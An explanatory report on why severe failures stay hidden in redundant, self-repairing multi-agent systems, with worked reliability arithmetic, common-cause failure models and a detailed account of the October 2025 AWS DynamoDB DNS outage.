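# Why critical failures hide in self-healing multi-agent systems, and how they can be found

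## What is a self-healing multi-agent system, and what is a critical failure in one?

A self-healing multi-agent system is a group of components, or agents, that each observe part of a situation and act on their own, and together detect faults and restore service without human help. The agents may be software controllers, robots, policies learned by trial and error, or language models that check one another's work. Designers give such systems spare components, automatic repair and several layers of protection, which prevent most of the common failures. The severe failures that remain tend to require an unusual combination of conditions that seldom occurs in normal operation.

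For example, an ambulance dispatch service might run as five identical copies, or replicas, on five servers. Each replica fails on average once in a hundred hours of running, a rate of 0.01 per hour. Each has its own agent, a small control program that detects the failure and repairs the replica in one hour on average. The replicas vote on every answer and need a majority, so the service keeps running with two replicas down and stops when three or more are down at once. How often it stops depends on the failure and repair rates and on whether the replicas fail independently.

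### From fault to error to failure

Engineers give "fault", "error" and "failure" distinct meanings, although the words are almost interchangeable in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, such as a programming mistake, a worn part or an attack. A fault is latent while it has no effect, which can last for years, and becomes active when some input or condition makes it produce an error.

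Computer memory shows the whole chain on a small scale. *Resilience Design Patterns* (Hukerikar and Engelmann, 2016), a technical report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the example of radiation flipping one bit of a stored number. The flip has no effect until a program reads the number. If the program then multiplies the number by zero, the error disappears, but if it uses the number to compute a memory address, the error spreads. Many memory chips have an error-correcting code that silently repairs one flipped bit, but several flips in the same word can exceed what the code can correct, in which case the program typically aborts.

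The chain repeats at every level of a system, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. When one replica in the ambulance service crashes, that replica has failed, but the service only has a fault, and callers notice nothing as long as the other four replicas agree. Avizienis and colleagues add that most of the faults left in large, complex software are hard to reproduce, because they become active only under rare and complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests.

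### Masking, fail-safe and non-masking

How a system behaves after a fault depends on which of its properties still hold. Gärtner's *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (1999) distinguishes safety properties (some bad thing never happens) from liveness properties (some good thing eventually happens). At a road junction, safety means that two lights are never green at the same time, and liveness means that every waiting car eventually gets a green light.

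A system that keeps both promises despite a fault masks the fault. A fail-safe system keeps only safety: *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) gives the example of a traffic-light controller that turns every light red when it detects an error. Nobody crashes, and nobody moves either. A non-masking system keeps only liveness, like a replicated database that goes on accepting reads and writes although one of its copies may be out of date. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Avizienis and colleagues use "fail-safe" for a system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor.)

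Masking is the most attractive of these and the hardest to see from outside. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (2018) notes that the rest of the system usually cannot observe the steps a component takes to tolerate a fault. A caller to the ambulance service gets the same answer whether five replicas are healthy or only three, although with three, one more crash would stop the service.

Masking also covers only some classes of fault, because designers cannot foresee every fault. For example, a toy program from Gärtner switches a variable *x* back and forth between 1 and 2, which are its legal states. A fault can set *x* to 0, and a repair rule then sets it back to 1. The value 0 is illegal but tolerated, since the program returns to a legal state once faults pause for long enough. Any other value, such as 3, is untolerated, and nothing guarantees that the program will recover from it.

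The guarantee sets no deadline for recovery, even from tolerated states. A self-healing system can therefore fail badly either because it has no repair for a state or because it recovers too late. For example, if three replicas crash, the agents will bring them back, but nobody sends ambulances in the meantime.

### The recovery loop

Self-healing runs as a loop, which *Learning Recovery Strategies for Dynamic Self-healing in Reactive Systems* (Sanabria, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2024) divides into monitoring the system's state, analysing it to find the fault, deciding what to do, and carrying out the recovery. In the ambulance service, an agent watches its replica's response times and alarms. When the readings look wrong, the agent has to judge whether the replica has crashed or is just busy, and then restart it or wait. After a restart, the replica has to copy the current data from the others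 before it can vote again and the service is back to full strength.

Each step can go wrong. Sanabria and colleagues point out that conventional self-healing has prepared responses only for failures its developers anticipated, and that local repairs do not guarantee that the whole system heals. Their own system learns repairs from corrective actions, which widens the range of failures it can handle. In a test application that tracked a mouse pointer, it detected and recovered from 55% to 92% of failures.

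*Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a system in which the decision step involves many agents. Each replica of a service has its own agent, which runs in a protected part of the server that can crash but cannot otherwise misbehave. The replica may misbehave in any way, including by imitating a healthy one. About every 30 seconds, the agent counts the failure alerts about its replica. Because healthy and faulty replicas can produce the same number of alerts, the agent cannot be certain from the count whether its replica is faulty, so it estimates the probability.

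The simplest rule in the study restarts a replica when that probability exceeds 0.9. Hammar and Li improve on it by letting each agent simulate a few steps ahead for both waiting and restarting, then choose the option with the lower expected cost. The cost accounts for leaving a faulty replica running, restarting a healthy one, and disrupting the service. With five replicas, the service is disrupted when more than two are faulty or restarting. A restart counts toward that limit just as a fault does, so if two replicas are already faulty, needlessly restarting a third disrupts the service.

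On a testbed of ten real replicas, with emulated attacks, network splits and power cuts, a coordinated version of the method took an average of 1.3 time steps, or about 40 seconds, to recover from a failure. A policy that restarted each replica every 20 steps took an average of 15.1 steps, or roughly seven and a half minutes.

Coordination matters a good deal, though. In a simulation with 70 replicas and a heavy penalty for disruption, Hammar and Li had the agents choose at the same time, each assuming that the others followed the 0.9 rule. The team's cost was 590.6, compared with 413.2 when every agent simply followed that rule. When a neural network gave better predictions of the other agents' choices, the cost fell below that of the simple rule. These costs are averages over 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each, which are enough to compare policies but too few to tell us much about a coincidence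 that occurs once in a million steps.

### Redundancy and safety functions

A loop of this kind needs redundancy while it works, which means having more than the task strictly requires, either in space or in time. *A Model of Actors and Grey Failures* (Bocchi, Lange and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a program that waits for a message over a link that briefly fails. The lost message can be masked by a second sender, which is redundancy in space, or by waiting and trying again after the first deadline has passed, which is redundancy in time.

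Spare components protect a system only to the extent that they fail independently. In Hammar and Li's model, a healthy replica fails in a given step with probability 0.05, but this rises to 0.10 if one replica it depends on is already faulty, and to 0.15 if two are. On their testbed, replicas that ran the same software version depended on each other in this way because they shared its weaknesses. When one cause, such as a regional power cut, disables several supposedly independent components together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

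Redundancy keeps the service running, whereas a safety function detects a dangerous condition and blocks, limits or stops the action, which usually degrades the service. Designers tend to combine several safety functions. A warehouse robot might plan its path around people, slow down when a separate sensor detects someone close by, and cut power to its motors when its bumper touches anything. An accident then happens only if the planner, the speed limiter and the bumper switch all fail to prevent it.

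In the ambulance service, a sensible safety function would block the restart of a working replica while two others are down. But the safety function can itself have faults. If it miscounts, it may treat a crashed replica as working and block a repair that the service needs. Because it rarely acts, a fault in it can stay latent until the function is needed.

### States, actions and how fast they multiply

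To say exactly when such defences fall short, we need to describe everything the system could be doing. An agent's local state is the current values of its variables. The joint state combines the local states of all agents and, in Gärtner's definition, the messages still in transit. An action is something an agent can do next, such as "wait" or "restart". A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of the system. The joint state-action space is the set of all combinations of the agents' states, the environment's state and the agents' actions.

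This space grows by multiplication. Suppose that each agent has 10 local states and 5 possible actions, and leave the environment and the messages aside:

| Agents | Joint states | Joint actions in each state | State-action combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 15,625 | 15,625,000,000 |

Six agents thus have 10^6 joint states and 5^6 = 15,625 joint actions in each state. A computer that checked a thousand combinations of state and action a second would need about six months to check them all, and that would cover only single steps. Over two steps from one fixed starting state, the six agents can act in 15,625 × 15,625 ways, or about 244 million.

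The number of combinations grows the same way in real systems. In Hammar and Li's model, each replica is either healthy or faulty and its agent either waits or restarts it, so *N* replicas have 2^*N* joint states and 2^*N* joint actions. A central controller that updated its probabilities exactly could not handle more than three replicas, partly because each replica can show any of 1,000 alert counts. Letting the agents choose one after another cuts the options to compare from 2^*N* to 2*N*, or from 32 to 10 for five replicas. Good decisions then take less computation to find, but the system still has just as many possible states, any of which may contain a failure.

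### Masked faults, degraded service and critical failures

Most of those situations do no harm. When one replica of the ambulance service crashes and the other four answer correctly and on time, the system has masked a fault. If the remaining replicas slow down under the extra load, or drop a feature such as live maps, the service is degraded. Avizienis and colleagues call this a partial failure because users still receive part of what they need. In practice, it can be hard to tell a masked fault from degraded service. Bocchi and colleagues describe "grey failures", which are subtle and often temporary, and may look different from different parts of the same system. They cite an estimate that engineers take a median of six days and five hours to diagnose a partial failure.

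A critical failure is one with severe consequences that the system's own recovery does not prevent or undo in time. How severe the consequences are, and how quickly the system must recover, depend on what it is used for. Avizienis and colleagues rank failures from minor ones, whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude larger. Losing three of five replicas for ten minutes is a critical failure for the ambulance service, even if the agents then repair every replica as designed, but it would be only a nuisance if the replicas served holiday photographs.

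A critical failure can also occur without any component going down. If all five replicas run the same faulty software and compute the same wrong address, they vote for it unanimously and the ambulance drives to the wrong street. The agents find nothing to repair, because faults with a common cause generally produce errors that the system's detection mechanisms cannot distinguish from one another.

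## Why are severe failures rare in such systems, and where do the remaining ones lie?

Severe failures are rare in a redundant, self-repairing system because several faults must occur before any of them is repaired. How often this happens depends on the likelihood of each fault and, much more, on whether the faults are independent. The ambulance service, with its five replicas, is small enough for us to calculate this by hand.

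### Five replicas and a one-hour repair

Each replica runs for 100 hours on average and then spends an hour under repair, so it is down about 1% of the time. Suppose for now that the replicas fail and recover independently. The chance that three particular replicas are down at the same moment is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. There are ten ways to choose three replicas out of five, so the chance that any three are down together is about ten in a million. Cases where four or five are down add less than 1% to that. The service therefore lacks a majority about 0.001% of the time, or about five minutes a year.

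How often the system stops depends on how often further crashes happen before repairs finish. With all five replicas healthy, one crashes every 20 hours on average. The other four then fail at a combined rate of 0.04 per hour, while the repair finishes at a rate of 1 per hour, so a second crash comes before the repair finishes in 0.04/1.04 of cases, or 1 in 26. With two replicas down, the other three fail at a combined rate of 0.03 per hour and the two repairs finish at a combined rate of 2 per hour, so a third crash comes first in 0.03/2.03 of cases, or about 1 in 68.

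Multiplying 20 hours by 26 and by 68 gives roughly 35,000 hours. The exact calculation, which also counts repair time and the cases in which one replica recovers and another then crashes, gives an average of 35,600 hours, or about four years, from a fresh start to the first loss of service. The outage lasts 20 minutes on average, because three agents are working on repairs and the first to finish restores the majority.

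*Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis* (2022) relies on the same pattern in repairable systems generally, where each additional breakdown is less likely than the last to occur before the earlier ones are repaired.

Nearly all of the protection comes from the repairs. Without them, the third crash would come after an average of 20 + 25 + 33 = 78 hours, which is sooner than a single replica would fail on its own. If repairs took two hours instead of one, the average time to the first outage would drop from 35,600 hours to about 9,500.

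### Layers of protection multiply in the same way

Engineers do similar arithmetic for safety functions. Take the warehouse robot with its path planner, speed limiter and bumper switch, and suppose that once in ten years a person steps in front of it in a way that could cause a serious injury. Each such occasion is a "demand" on the protective layers. The planner misses 1 demand in 10, the speed limiter 1 in 100 and the bumper switch 1 in 100. The accident rate is then

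0.1 per year × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.000001 per year,

or one accident in a million years.

This is an impressive figure for three fairly ordinary devices, but it assumes that the speed limiter misses 1 in 100 of the demands *that the planner has already missed*. That rate may differ from the limiter's miss rate across all demands. For example, a person whom the planner's camera cannot make out in bad light may be just as hard for the limiter's sensor to detect.

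Suppose that a single electrical fault has disabled all three layers on 1 demand in 1,000. Accidents then happen about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often as before. Someone who tested each layer separately would hardly notice the difference, since an extra 1 in 1,000 barely changes a miss rate of 1 in 100.

### When one cause takes out every replica

The calculation for the ambulance service implicitly relied on the same assumption. We can test it by keeping each replica's failure rate at 0.01 per hour but attributing 5% of it to a shared cause that takes down all five replicas together. That cause occurs on average once every 2,000 hours (0.0005 per hour), and the agents then need about 47 minutes on average to bring three replicas back.

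The service is now down for about three and a half hours a year instead of five minutes, even though each replica is as reliable as before. Increasing the number of replicas from five to seven would let the service survive three crashes. That cuts the downtime from independent failures by a factor of nearly 30, but it cuts total downtime by only about 5%, because the shared cause takes down seven replicas as easily as five.

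This way of splitting the failure rate is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. If λ is a component's total failure rate, the model writes

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ,

where the first part is independent and the second is shared. The number β is thus the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause, here 0.05.

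A common-cause failure needs both a root cause, such as a programming error, and a property that exposes several components to it at once, which Rausand and Lundteigen call a coupling factor. Their examples include shared software, location and maintenance staff. Copies of one language model have an especially strong coupling factor, since they share all their training. Engineers can reduce the coupling by separating components or making them different from one another. However, Rausand and Lundteigen report that some industries avoid using different components, partly because varied equipment makes mistakes during maintenance more likely.

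The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables every component. β is also hard to estimate. The international safety standard IEC 61508 provides a 37-question checklist that gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that make safety decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary and that many of the questions are ambiguous.

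The nuclear industry has better data, because it records actual events. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a refinement that estimates separately how often one cause disables exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. For one class of motor-driven pumps, the paper estimates that about 1% of failure events disable both pumps of a pair. The share rises to about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as debris or extreme temperature.

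Even a β of 1% would raise the ambulance service's lost time about ninefold, and β is probably higher for software replicas than for pumps. Two pumps of the same make wear out at different times, but five replicas with the same programming error will all crash on the same input if they all receive it.

### Failure states can be numerous and still seldom visited

A system's failure region is the set of states, actions and timings that lead to a critical failure. Calling this region "narrow" can mean that the system rarely visits it, that the failure requires a precise coincidence, or that few paths lead there. A region that is narrow in one of these senses often isn't a tiny part of the joint state-action space.

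In the ambulance service, each replica is up or down, which gives 2^5 = 32 configurations. Ten of these have three replicas down, five have four down and one has all five down, so half of the configurations (16) are failures. Anyone who picked configurations at random from a list would find a failure almost at once.

The running system spends 95% of its time with all replicas healthy and nearly 5% with one down, so six of the 32 configurations account for 99.9% of the total. The failure region in this example is small only in the share of time the system spends there. A tester who can set the state directly can reach it every time by shutting down three replicas.

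The same count can help us choose what to shut down. Reliability engineers look for minimal cut sets, which are the smallest groups of components whose joint failure stops the system. The ambulance service has ten, one for each group of three replicas.

### Some failures need a coincidence in time

Suppose that two of the agents each update a shared record once an hour, at random moments, and that two updates within 50 milliseconds of each other corrupt it. The second agent's update does damage if it falls within a 100-millisecond window around the first agent's, 50 milliseconds on either side. An hour is 36,000 times as long as this window, so a collision happens about once in 36,000 hours.

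That is nearly the same rate as the loss of three replicas, but shutting down components would not reveal this fault, because all five replicas can be healthy when it happens. A failure can also require both conditions. If the corrupted record does harm only while one particular replica is down, which is about 1% of the time, the wait grows to 3.6 million hours, or about 400 years.

The figure depends on the agents acting at random moments. Two agents with fixed hourly timers will collide every hour if the timers start together, but never if they start half an hour apart and their clocks keep time. A test with one pair of starting times may therefore produce a collision every hour or none at all, and neither result shows how often the agents collide in service.

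*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) studies rare events that come from unusual combinations of timer values. In such cases, knowing which components are up or down isn't enough to tell how close the system is to failure. The order of events can matter as well as their spacing. Suppose that a main server breaks, and so does the switch that transfers its work to a spare. The broken switch does no harm if it breaks after the transfer, but if it breaks before the main server does, the spare is useless.

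### Most failures of one kind take the same path

A region can also be narrow in the sense that few paths lead into it. Large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how quickly the chances of rare events shrink, has a precise result about this. *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory* (Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) presents it for a system that follows fixed laws of motion but is subject to small random disturbances.

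Without the disturbances, such a system drifts along a predictable course. To end up somewhere unusual, it has to depart from that course, and the disturbances have to supply the difference. Every path therefore has a cost, which the theory calls its action, *S*. In the simplest case, one takes the gap at each moment between the system's velocity along the path and the velocity it would have had by drifting, squares it, and adds up half of these squares over the whole path. The probability that the system stays close to the path is then roughly

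exp(−*S*/ε),

where ε is a small number that measures the strength of the disturbances.

Since *S* is divided by the small number ε inside an exponential, modest differences in action become very large differences in probability. Take two routes to the same failure, with actions of 1 and 1.5. When ε is 0.1, the lower-action route is about 150 times as likely as the other. When ε is 0.05, it is about 22,000 times as likely. As the disturbances shrink towards zero, if the rare event happens, it almost certainly happens close to the path with the smallest action. *Large Deviations in Stochastic Dynamics* (2026) adds that this path corresponds to one specific pattern of disturbances.

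A server crash is too large to count as a small push, so this version of the theory doesn't cover the ambulance service. *Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) uses a version that does, provided components fail much more slowly than repairs restore them. It treats the probability of each unlikely step as proportional to a power of a small number ε, and the paths with the lowest total exponent account for most of the probability of failure.

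For the ambulance service, ε is the failure rate divided by the repair rate, or 0.01. Once one replica is down, the probability that a second crashes before the first is repaired is about 4ε, because four replicas could fail. The probability that a third then crashes before either of those two is repaired is about 3ε/2. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 6ε², or 6 in 10,000. So about one in 1,700 crashes that occur while the other replicas are healthy leads to an outage.

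Most outages (96%) are therefore bursts, in which three replicas crash before any of them recovers. Half of these bursts take less than about 70 minutes from the first crash to the third, and nine in ten take less than three hours, although crashes in this service normally come about 20 hours apart. In the other outages, some replicas recover before three are down at once, as when two crashes are followed by a recovery and then two more crashes. Each recovery makes such a sequence about 26 times less likely.

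A tester can therefore concentrate on bursts and skip the many ways the service could decline into an outage over several days. Reijsbergen and colleagues find that their method works well when a system is dependable because its components are reliable, but less well when it is dependable because it has many spares.

There may also be more than one relatively likely path to failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) describes failure regions made up of several disconnected parts, and warns that a method that settles on one part can miss the others. The common cause described earlier is one such path. It takes the system from five healthy replicas to none in a single step, and with β at 5% it accounts for about 95% of all outages. Bursts account for only the remaining 5%, so studying them alone would miss most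 outages.

### Recovery brings failures of its own

Repairs help, but they also create ways to fail that a system without self-healing wouldn't have. Each repair is an action the system takes on itself, usually by removing a component from service for a while.

One risk is that repairs overlap. Hammar and Li mention schemes that restart every replica once a week, whether or not it is faulty. Suppose that the ambulance service adopts such a scheme, that each restart takes an hour, and that the agents choose their times independently. If the restarts don't prevent any crashes, each replica is absent 1.6% of the time instead of 1%. An outage requires three replicas to be absent at once, so the service lacks a majority for about four times as much of the time as before (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6). Taking turns would prevent the restarts from overlapping with one another, but each restart would still use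 up one of the two spare replicas.

Agents also act on information that may be outdated. Suppose one of five replicas is down and the agents of two others are about to restart them. Each agent checks how many replicas are working, finds four, and concludes, correctly at that moment, that the service can spare one more. A fraction of a second later, three replicas are down, although neither agent malfunctioned. A safety function that relied on the same count would have approved both restarts. Automation that acted on an outdated plan also contributed to the outage of an Amazon Web Services region in October 2025.

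Other severe failures come from latent faults, which accumulate because masking works so well. If one agent silently stops doing repairs, its replica stays down after the next crash, and the service can then survive only one more crash instead of two. The service's average time between outages falls from about four years to about five weeks, and the time it loses to outages rises about sixtyfold. In Hammar and Li's design, a timeout detects an agent that has crashed, but it would miss one that stopped doing its job while still signaling that it was running.

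Latent faults build up in safety functions too. Suppose the robot's speed limiter and its bumper switch each develop a hidden fault once in 50 years, and a technician tests both once a year. A hidden fault then lasts six months on average, so each device is not working about 1% of the time, which is the miss rate of 1 in 100 from the earlier calculation.

Multiplying the two rates suggests that both devices will miss 1 demand in 10,000. The correct figure is 1 in 7,500, even if the faults are independent, because the chance of a hidden fault in either device is lowest just after the yearly test and highest just before the next one, so the bad periods coincide. Rausand and Lundteigen give a formula that adds common causes. If *T* is the time between tests, the average probability that both devices fail to act is about

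[(1 − β)λ*T*]²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

With λ*T* = 0.02 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00012 and the second is 0.0005, so both devices miss the same demand about once in 1,600 demands. The accident that was expected once in a million years is now expected once in 160,000 years. Four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from the 5% of faults that the two devices share.

### A large fleet makes a rare event frequent

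These figures are for a single system. An operator who runs one ambulance service for a year has a 78% chance of seeing no outage from independent crashes, but a company that runs 10,000 such services should expect an outage in one of them about every three and a half hours. An accident that occurs once in a million years per robot happens about once a year in a fleet of a million robots.

At this scale, the question is therefore how often failures will occur rather than whether they ever will, provided that the systems fail independently. They may not if the whole fleet runs the same software. A common cause could then stop thousands of services on the same day, with long periods between such days, even if the average failure rate stayed the same. That would be far worse for anyone who needs an ambulance, since the neighbouring district's service might be down as well.

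### Does more redundancy make things worse?

In the calculations so far, redundancy makes a system safer, though less so when failures share a common cause. Some critics argue that redundancy can also increase the danger. The best known is the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and may thereby create new categories of accident. At Chernobyl, for instance, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

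Perrow thinks that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee and are so tightly coupled that a disturbance spreads before anyone can understand it and step in. Many self-healing systems have both properties. Their agents react to one another's actions, and they do so within seconds because automatic repair is meant to be fast.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. He warned that adding guards can increase the risks they are there to reduce, because the new guards may introduce a shared cause of failure, people may shirk when they count on others to be vigilant, and an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks.

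A small change to the ambulance service shows how the first of these could work. Suppose one crash in 1,000 also takes down all the other replicas, for instance because the crashing replica sends a message that crashes every replica that reads it. Each extra replica then adds protection but is also another possible source of that message.

| Replicas | Minutes lost per year to independent crashes | Minutes lost per year to crashes that spread | Total |
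|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 154 | 13 | 167 |
| 5 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 28 | 28 |
| 9 | less than 0.01 | 35 | 35 |

Going from three replicas to five improves the service greatly, but going from five to seven makes it slightly worse. The benefit of each addition shrinks quickly while the harm stays about the same, so at some point the harm exceeds the benefit. That point depends on the chance that a crash spreads, which designers seldom know.

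Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's reasons by simulating a simple security system while adding guards to it. The results supported two of the three, including the shared cause of failure. Such a simulation can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often real organisations have had so many guards that adding another does harm.

The main reply comes from high-reliability theory, which grew out of studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, which are about as complex and tightly coupled as work can be. They accept that the idea of "normal" accidents seems well grounded in experience and theory, but want to explain why some organisations still do so well. High-reliability theorists generally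 argue that people can compensate for complexity by training constantly, sharing overlapping responsibilities and reporting small errors before they combine into large ones.

Overlapping responsibilities are a form of redundancy, so the two schools disagree less about the arithmetic of redundancy than about whether an organisation can find shared causes of failure faster than it creates them. On an aircraft carrier, the people who look for trouble are on deck and can see much of it coming. A self-healing system masks most small errors, so its staff cannot learn from them. This weakens the analogy with the carrier and makes Perrow's argument the stronger one, unless the system records its repairs and somebody reads the record.

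The nuclear industry, where Perrow began, offers some contrary evidence. In the American data that Ma and colleagues use, common-cause failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Better engineering and maintenance could explain the fall, though changes in reporting might account for part of it. The last four years of the data include only two complete common-cause failures, the most serious kind. Ma and colleagues list this scarcity among the biggest problems for their future work, because it makes the likelihood of another such failure hard to estimate.

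## How did redundant automation bring down an AWS region in October 2025?

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a timing fault in automated software disrupted the Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres run by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption began at 11:48 pm Pacific time in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, and ended at 2:20 the following afternoon. Engineers had repaired the original damage by 2:25 am by restoring the database's missing network addresses, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours.

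### The Planner and the Enactors

Before a program can use DynamoDB, it has to look up the service's network address. It sends DynamoDB's name to the Domain Name System (DNS), which replies with the numerical address of a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests across many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region. Their health and capacity change constantly, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically.

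The automation has two parts. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing which load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. A DNS Enactor carries out the plan by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres. They do the same work independently, so the records stay up to date even if one or two fail.

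The DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard later gave more detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor builds a complete new set of records for each plan, then changes a single pointer to direct customers to the new set. If the new plan is bad, an operator can point back to the previous set.

DynamoDB has several endpoints, which are the names customers can use to reach it. Before changing an endpoint, an Enactor takes a lock that keeps other Enactors from changing it at the same time. Each lock covers only one endpoint, because Howard's team thought a lock across all of them would make the system too complicated. After applying a plan, an Enactor deletes much older plans so that they don't accumulate.

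### How an old plan replaced a new one

A race condition is a fault that causes harm only when concurrent actions happen in a particular order. This one involved two Enactors, here called A and B. Howard made up the plan numbers for illustration.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, confirms that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts working through the endpoints. Several times in a row, another Enactor holds the lock that A needs, so A waits and tries again.
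2. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B picks up plan 145 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
3. B starts its clean-up, which selects plans much older than 145 for deletion, including plan 110.
4. A finally gets the lock for the main regional endpoint and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. A's check that its plan was the newer one is out of date by now.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110, and with it every address for that endpoint.

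Each of these actions was reasonable on its own. Retrying ensures that every endpoint eventually gets the plan. One check at the start is usually enough because applying a plan rarely takes long. The clean-up prevents the system from running out of DNS records, and it keeps recent plans in case an operator needs one. The designers had considered that a late Enactor might install a slightly old plan, which would do little harm because the next plan would soon replace it. They had not expected an Enactor to install a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it.

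The endpoint's pointer now led to a plan that no longer existed. DNS does not treat this as an error, so programs that looked up DynamoDB got a valid reply with no addresses.

The next plan should have fixed this quickly. But when an Enactor switches to a new plan, it also updates a rollback record to point to the previously active plan. That plan was missing, and the code could not handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing. Route 53 makes all the changes in such an update or none of them, so the whole update failed. It failed for all three Enactors because they run the same code, making this a common-cause failure.

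Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Engineers had added all of them to make the system more reliable. The race condition requires at least two Enactors, so running only one would have prevented it, but DNS would then have gone without updates whenever that Enactor failed.

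People therefore had to restore the records. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Many of the team's repair tools relied on a working Enactor. The team could have restored the records without them, but fixing some internal tools first made the repair faster. It restored the records at 2:25 am, but some customers had to wait until 2:40 because DNS caches had stored the empty reply.

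### Recovery caused further failures

The next problem arose in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. AWS explains that a management program holds a lease on each physical server and must check in with that server every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the outage. Virtual servers already running continued to work normally, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

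When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that the renewals timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the program made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am, every physical server had a lease again.

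New virtual servers could then start, but there was a backlog of the network settings they needed. From 6:21 am, the program that distributes these settings fell further behind, so some new servers started without a working connection. Distribution returned to normal at 10:36 am.

The missing settings made health checks unreliable in AWS's Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads traffic across customers' servers. The checks often failed for new servers whose settings had not fully arrived, even though the servers were healthy. The system removed these servers from DNS and put them back when the next check succeeded. This constant switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic response that took out of service capacity in entire groups of data centres. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 am and turned off the automatic response at 9:36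 am, which restored the healthy capacity. They turned it on again at 2:09 pm.

A smaller failure affected the website where customers ask AWS for help. The site switched to another region as designed, but a program that supplied account information began giving invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate users. Its designers had made the site ignore the program if it gave no answer, but they had not prepared for wrong answers.

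### What Amazon changed

By 5:38 am, AWS had turned off the Planner and the Enactors in every region, because the same race could have happened anywhere. Existing DNS records keep working without them, but AWS could no longer add capacity automatically. Howard says that his team had fixed the race by 22 October and that the fix had reached all regions by 28 October.

To check the fix, the team wrote a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that software can use to work out every possible sequence of steps. They found that the original design did not contain the race. It came from small differences between the design and the running code that had built up over the years, so a model of the original design would not have revealed it.

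AWS also announced changes to the other services. One limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Another limits incoming work to the network-settings program based on the length of its queue. A third adds tests of EC2 lease recovery to the large-scale tests AWS already ran.

Howard also raised the option of sending routine changes in capacity or traffic through a separate, slower process. Most new plans concerned such changes, which could take hours without harm. With a separate process, there would have been fewer plans, and the late Enactor's plan would not have been so far out of date. But the fast process would then run only in emergencies, so nobody could be sure it would work when needed.

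### Which conditions had to coincide?

Amazon has not published a list of the conditions behind the outage or of the tests that could have produced them, so the table below is this report's analysis of the public accounts. A component test runs one part of the system on its own, a load test puts the whole system under heavy demand, and an interleaving test controls the order in which concurrent programs take their steps.

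| Condition | Component test | Load test | Interleaving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Enactor falls many plans behind | Yes, by repeatedly refusing it the lock | Possibly | Yes |
| It writes its old plan after the newer one is in place but before the clean-up deletes the old one | No | Only by luck | Yes |
| No Enactor can apply a new plan when the active one is missing | Yes, by deleting the active plan first | Unlikely | Yes, if it includes the rollback record |
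| The EC2 program cannot catch up once many leases have expired | No | Yes, by starting with expired leases | Unlikely |

The first three conditions had to coincide for the DNS record to become and stay empty. The fourth prolonged the disruption after engineers had repaired DNS.

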